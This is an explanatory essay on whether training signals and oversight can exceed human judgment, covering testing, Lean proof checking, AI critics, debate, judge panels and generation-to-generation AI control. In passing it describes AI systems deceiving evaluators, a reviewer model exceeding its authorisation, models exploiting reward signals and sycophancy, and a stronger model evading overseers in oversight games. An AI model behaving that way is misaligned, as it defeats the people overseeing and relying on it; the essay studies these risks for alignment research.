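Testing can still catch mistakes that training missed, because a company can spend a month checking one test answer when it could spend only minutes on each answer in training. It can also test for behaviour that is easy to judge even when the work itself is not. For example, someone who knows no statistics can read a log and see whether the reviewer opened files without permission.

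Suppose the company finds from such logs that its reviewer sometimes exceeds what it is authorised to do, and cancels the release. Testing would have caught a fault that training left in place. But testers can recognise when the reviewer oversteps a stated limit, so this success would show little about advice whose errors they would not notice.

Some behaviour is also too dangerous to test directly. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the central problem as "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need an AI system to reject a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, but they can't safely offer it one. They can stage a fake opportunity, but a capable model may recognise that it isn't real. According to the essay, inaccurate evaluation is a further problem that makes this one worse.

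Sam Marks worries that tests of current models may not reveal what later ones will do. Training rewards a trick only once a model can perform it well, so deception might appear suddenly as models improve. Honest behaviour in a weaker model would then be partly a sign that it could not yet deceive its evaluators.

### What does "controllable" mean here?

Belrose and Pope are right that developers have unusual control over a model's behaviour on questions whose answers they can score. Developers can raise or lower the probability of almost any answer they can recognise. When they cannot score the answers, or score them wrongly, this ability does not let them control whether the model answers correctly.

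Developers may still be able to limit what the model does. They can deny it internet access, require permission before it sends anything, and turn it off. Ryan Greenblatt suggests a similar kind of control in the comments under Byrnes's post. Developers would train, test and use a system with enough safeguards that it could not cause a catastrophe, while still getting a lot of useful work from it. They would not need to establish that it shared their aims.

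Greenblatt points out that this weaker definition of "controllable" does not support the claim that each generation of controllable AI can help to control the next. He imagines AI systems that behave well until their tasks become extremely hard for a human to oversee, and then turn against people. Every earlier generation would have met the definition. He thinks the argument would succeed if each generation could ensure real alignment in the next, but that requires a good answer on exactly the questions that people cannot judge.

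The difference matters even for a model with no hostile aims. The company in the drug example could restrict its AI reviewer to the project's files, record everything it does and switch it off at any time. The company still might be unable to tell whether the recommendation about the next five years of research was the model's best guess or the answer the doctor would have liked.

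## Can people get a training signal better than their own judgment?

The doctor who scored the trial reviews worked alone for a day. The company could give her a second reviewer, an AI model that looks for errors in the first model's work, or software that checks some of that work. Together they would be the evaluator, and their scores could be far better than hers. If this kind of help improves as fast as the models it is used to train, flawed human judgment will limit only the developers who rely on it alone.

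This is a better reply than any appeal to gradient descent. But the company would still have to know that the arrangement gives the right scores on work the doctor could not judge.

### When is checking easier than doing?

Most plans for a better training signal assume that checking an answer is easier than finding it, which is clearly true for some problems. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 tests, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A teacher who could never have found the factors can still correctly reward a model for them every time.

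The factors are enough to settle the question, but many important claims have no such easy proof. A single successful run doesn't prove that a program is free of bugs, even though one crash is enough to prove that it has one. The doctor can confirm a reported error, but she can't confirm in a day that 40,000 lines of code contain no others. Checking also becomes harder when training has shaped an answer to pass the check, as in the programming experiment on misleading answers.

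The same imperfect checker also becomes less useful as the task gets harder. Suppose a checker rewards every correct solution and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. If a model solves half the problems it attempts, 99 per cent of the rewarded solutions are right. If it solves one problem in a hundred, only about half are right. If it solves one in a thousand, more than 90 per cent are wrong. Developers want better training signals mainly for tasks that models rarely get right, and those tasks need the most reliable checkers.

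### What does a proof checker check?

Formal proof checkers come closest to giving people a training signal better than their own judgment. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and what came before. A confident tone or greater length doesn't affect the result. People can therefore reward a correct proof that none of them could have found or even followed.

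On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version.

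The warning proved justified the next day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the proofs without a Lean version.

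People have to check those proofs, which takes time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven notable and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems. The mathematician also asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination", an answer that someone would also have to check.

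Even when a proof has been formally verified, people still have to judge whether the formal version matches the written one. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the written paper.

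Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, mathematicians were reading a different argument from the one Lean checked. A developer who rewarded the written paper because the code had passed would have trained the model on an argument nobody had verified.

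A mistake in the statement of the theorem would be worse. Goldbach's conjecture, still unproven, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody translating it into Lean forgot to require that the two numbers be prime, Lean would accept a trivial proof. So people still have to read the statement, although reading a few lines is far less work than reading a thousand pages.

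Lean also checks only whether a proof is logically correct. According to Scientific American, experts complained that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. A model trained only to produce proofs that Lean accepts would have no incentive to cite anyone.

Most work outside mathematics has no equivalent of Lean. In the drug trial, a proof checker could confirm that a formula is right assuming the 600 readings are independent, but it couldn't confirm that they are. Developers who want to train on such tasks have to use weaker evidence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes options that include AI judges, a model's confidence in its own answers, and agreement among several attempts. According to the survey, the less a training signal depends on independent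 evidence, the more vulnerable it is to shared errors and to models that exploit it.

### Can AI critics make a person a better judge?

A critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's work. With its help, the doctor only has to decide whether each flaw it points out is real, which is often much easier than deciding whether a 200-page report is sound.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI tested whether a language model acting as a critic could help people find bugs in computer code. When the code contained mistakes that a language model had made naturally, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to those of human contractors 63 per cent of the time. The critic also found more bugs than the contractors did, but it sometimes invented bugs, which could mislead the people using it. Contractors working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and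 reported fewer invented ones.

In debate, two models argue for different answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the model that won. Bowkis explains in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* that this approach relies on the assumption that refuting an opponent's lie is easier than misleading the judge. If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and a judge can supervise debaters who know more than she does. Bowkis adds that people may not be able to judge a debate between two sufficiently powerful models.

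Debate might well correct the doctor's mistake about the 600 readings. Suppose one model argues that the readings are independent. Its opponent could suggest simulating trials of a drug that does nothing, with 60 patients and ten nearly identical readings from each, and analysing the data with the doctor's shortcut. At the usual threshold, her shortcut would wrongly find an effect in about half of these trials, compared with about 5 per cent for a sound method. She could run the simulation herself, so she wouldn't need to trust either debater.

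Experiments on debate have usually hidden some information from the judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had two models argue about a story the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48 to 76 per cent.

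These are large improvements, and no judge had access to the correct answers. But the judges' only disadvantage was that they didn't have the text, and once a debater quoted the right sentence, they could understand it as well as anybody. A debate about the next five years of drug research might depend on evidence that takes years of training to interpret, or on a prediction that no quotation can settle.

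Debate also relies on at least one debater raising the problem. If both are copies of a model that learned the doctor's shortcut from her labels, both may fail to mention it. If one does and she rejects the objection, training rewards the model that defended the error. Khan and colleagues had an answer key, so they could measure how often their judges were right. Without one, developers could still count how often judges agree or change their minds, but a persuasive falsehood can also produce agreement.

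### Can a model supply its own labels?

If a model already knows more than its evaluators, developers could try to train it on its own knowledge. Jiaxin Wen, who also led the study on misleading answers, proposed a way to do this with colleagues in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Their method searches for a set of labels that make sense together. It scores each possible set by

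α · Σ log p(label | question, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here p is the probability the model assigns to one label given all the others, and α sets how much this probability counts relative to logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search begins with a few random labels, then adds and changes labels to raise the score. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

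A set of labels can be scored without a person saying which statements are true. If the labels are correct, they follow a pattern that lets the model predict each label from the rest. Random labels have no pattern, so they score badly.

On three tasks, including checking solutions to school mathematics problems and recognising common misconceptions, the method did about as well as training on correct labels and better than training on labels from crowdworkers. On another task, guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, it was about 80 per cent accurate, compared with about 60 per cent for people. The ceiling claim fails here even more clearly than in the experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, because the model did better than people without any human labels for the task.

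The method can find only patterns that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers tested it on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance. The developers' own wishes may be just as arbitrary to the model. For example, a company might want its reviewer to recommend a drug only if hospitals in poor countries could afford it, and the model can't discover that policy by making its labels agree with each other.

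Labels that fit together can also be false. The doctor's opinions on statistics follow a pattern, and a model that has read many textbooks may be able to predict them as easily as it predicts the truth. Wen and colleagues knew their method had found the truth because they could compare its labels with known correct answers.

Using agreement as a reward has a similar weakness. It can make a model give its usual answer more reliably, but it can't correct that answer when it's wrong. Suppose a model answers the question about the 600 readings eight times, and training gives a reward of 1 to whichever answer is most common. If five attempts wrongly call the readings independent, each of those gets a push of +3/7 relative to the average of the other seven, and each of the three correct attempts gets −5/7. The model becomes more likely to repeat its mistake. If five of the eight attempts had been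 right, the same procedure would have helped.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

A company could also ask several AI judges and average their scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain how much this helps. Suppose J judges make errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. A correlation of zero means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of one means that all the judges make the same errors. The panel is then as good as

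J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This is the formula that statisticians use for repeated measurements, so the panel has the same problem as the 600 readings in the drug trial.

In tests, a panel of four AI judges was worth about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges. At that correlation, a panel of a hundred would be worth only about 1.8, and adding more judges could not raise that much further.

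Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If three judges each give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three may have overrated it. Afrin and Shihab give a general proof that nobody can identify shared errors from the judges' scores without outside evidence or further assumptions about the errors.

They also measured how well panels choose between answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and at least one answer was right for about 37 per cent of the problems. A panel of five judges, choosing the answer with the highest average score, picked a right answer for 10 per cent of all 120 problems. The best single judge did so for 7.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The panel beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval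 from 0.3 to 5.8. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat a simple average.

Checking the panel was difficult. On mathematics problems, two further judges from different model families ranked answers somewhat similarly, with a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended requests, their correlation was −0.21, which means their rankings were slightly opposed. Developers auditing the panel would therefore reach different conclusions depending on which judge they used. Afrin and Shihab also derived an upper bound on how badly a panel can go wrong, but with 80 pairs of checked answers it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

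People can also look for an evaluator's mistakes before they affect training. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained two language models to play a game against five preference models, which predict which of two answers people would choose. The first language model writes an answer meant to keep disagreement among the five low. The second reads that answer and writes an alternative meant to make them disagree as much as possible. Pairs that cause a lot of disagreement are good candidates for human review.

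Disagreement among the five preference models helped identify their mistakes. Their average prediction was right 92 per cent of the time on the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement, but only 59 per cent of the time on the tenth with the most. After training, 9.6 per cent of the pairs that the two language models produced caused high disagreement and also fooled the preference models, up from 4.4 per cent before training. A reviewer who looked only at high-disagreement pairs would therefore find about twice as many mistakes per pair generated as before training.

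However, the high-disagreement pairs contained only about half of the mistakes in the trained models' output. The rest would have gone unnoticed, and all five preference models may share some of them. The experiment also used another language model, standing in for human preferences, to determine what counted as a mistake. Formenti and colleagues say it remains to be shown whether correcting the mistakes makes an evaluator more robust. Gao and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect that it would, because more comparisons led to better policies, but continued optimisation of those policies still exposed new mistakes.

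### Can a model answer for a better evaluator than it had?

In the previous examples, developers tried to improve the scores. They could also keep the flawed scores and tell the model what is wrong with them. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, add a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any used in training and hope the model will behave accordingly. As in inoculation prompting, the improvement comes from the prompt.

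They tested this on sycophancy about simple sums. A user gives an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model has to say whether it is correct. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| User's answer | Reward if the model accepts it | Reward if the model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

In training, s varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt included a description of how suggestible the evaluator was. If values in that range are equally likely, accepting a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, so training without that description would not favor the truth. With the description, the model can learn that honesty earns more reward when s is below 1 and flattery earns more when s is above 1. After training, the researchers changed the description to say that the evaluator had zero suggestibility,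 a setting that never appeared in training.

The rate of sycophantic errors averaged 21.6 per cent, compared with 47.9 per cent for ordinary training on the same rewards. With random descriptions, the rate was 47.6 per cent, so the extra words alone did not help. The 21.6 per cent average covers nine training runs. In six of them, the model learned to follow the description, and in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as the original model.

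About half of the training rewards favoured honesty, and the description identified which half, so the result is less surprising than it seems. Such a description is valuable, but the developers knew how suggestible the evaluator was in every example because they had set the level themselves. A company would have to estimate it for real people.

The other test used only biased material. Harris and colleagues trained a small Llama model on political articles written from four positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each article's position stated in the prompt. They then asked the model for unbiased articles. An AI judge rated it even-handed on 64.8 per cent of the test topics, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without the positions in its prompts.

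The original model, with no training on the biased articles, scored 82.0 per cent on the same request, though it also refused to answer more often. The descriptions repaired a little under half of the damage from the biased articles, so leaving the articles out would have worked better. The comparison is still relevant to developers who have no unbiased data on a subject, but it gives them a reason to ask whether they need to train on that subject at all. The judge came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the scores only as a sign of which method did better.

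For questions that nobody can judge, the company would describe an evaluator who knows everything relevant. The model might then report what it believes, or it might imagine a slightly stricter version of the doctor, who still thinks that the 600 readings are independent. Models of either kind could earn the same rewards in training, so the 2026 impossibility theorem still applies. The method also needs developers to describe what is wrong with their evaluators, and they can't describe a mistake that they don't know they are making.

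### Can each generation of AI control the next?

Belrose and Pope argue in their essay that people could continue to control AIs even at very high levels of capability, because "each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next generation." People would only have to check the first generation, which is not much more capable than the people checking it.

The claim is most convincing where the check stays the same across generations of AI. Lean will apply the same rules to the tenth generation's proofs as to the first's, no matter how much more capable the tenth is. Each generation could also translate more of its work into forms that Lean or a simulation can check, as in the debate about the 600 readings. AI would then improve the training signal without anyone having to trust the AI.

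The case that people can get a signal better than their own judgment is weaker when one generation of models provides the training signal for the next. Suppose the doctor's labels teach the first generation her mistake about the 600 readings. If the company uses that model to score the second generation, the model will mark down reviews that point out the mistake. Some students in the weak-to-strong experiments removed random errors but kept predictable ones. A chain of models that each did this could become very consistent and still share the doctor's mistake.

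In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how well such a chain might work against a model trying to get past its overseers. They had models of different abilities play games in which one side oversees the other, and used the results to predict what happens when a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. They considered a total gap of 400 points on a scale like chess ratings, where the stronger player would have odds of about ten to one. The overseers' estimated chance of success was 51.7 per cent in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia (a party game about finding hidden traitors), 10.0 per cent in finding a backdoor in code, and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The chances fell further for stronger systems.

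These estimates come from simple games and fitted curves, so the exact percentages mean little. The estimates also assume the stronger model is an opponent. Belrose and Pope expect training to prevent that. If they are right, the overseers would be correcting honest mistakes, which is much easier. But the large difference between debate and the other games suggests that success depends heavily on the kind of task, so one encouraging result with debate would not establish the general claim.

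In a comment under Byrnes's post, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the first generation of roughly human-level AI systems could also do much of the research on how to make their successors safe. They would be fast and cheap, and developers could run many copies. He therefore thinks that optimism about these systems justifies considerable optimism about more capable ones.

Greenblatt has several reservations. AI systems may be far better than people at some things while still worse at others, so problems with oversight could begin before these systems have sped up safety research much. Progress in safety also has to keep up with progress in capabilities, which AI would speed up too. He imagines that making the next generation safe might take the equivalent of 300 of the best safety researchers working for 500 years. He is somewhat optimistic that this can be done if developers can delay by one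 to three years at a critical point. Even if AI systems had exactly human abilities, he would put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at around 15 per cent on the default path, because developers would run so many of them so fast.

He also worries that it may be hard to get useful work out of these systems in "fuzzy domains like alignment", even if they have no hostile aims. Some alignment research does have a clear score. An AI could invent a new method of weak-to-strong training, run it on questions with known answers and measure the performance gap recovered. If it cheated by finding the answers, people could discover this by testing the method on fresh questions. But the method is meant for questions without known answers. If the argument that it will carry over to those questions is mistaken, no low score will reveal the error, and the people who review the argument are in much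 the same position as the doctor.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, objects that AI systems working on safety would have to compete with equally fast systems working on other things, including more dangerous AI. Greenblatt replies that a safety method that works at any level of capability might take less effort to develop than an uncontrollably powerful AI. If so, the safety researchers could finish first without stopping the other work. Nesov answers that speeding up all the work doesn't obviously help safety research if it is behind.

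MikhailSamin expects rewards to shape AI systems easily below a certain level of capability and worries about the systems above it. Belrose and Pope's claim holds only if there is no such level, or if the systems below it can do what people could not. Each step in their chain also has to work. If each generation independently had a 95 per cent chance of passing on what its designers intended, ten in a row would succeed about 60 per cent of the time. The true chance would be higher if later generations could notice and repair earlier failures, but that again requires a check that did not inherit the failure.

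Sam Marks agrees with Greenblatt that there are reasonable hopes for this process, but he doesn't think they justify putting the risk of failure below 1 per cent without a concrete proposal for how each generation would align the next. He guesses that this is his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope, and he asks them for an argument that goes beyond a feeling that gradual improvement should work.
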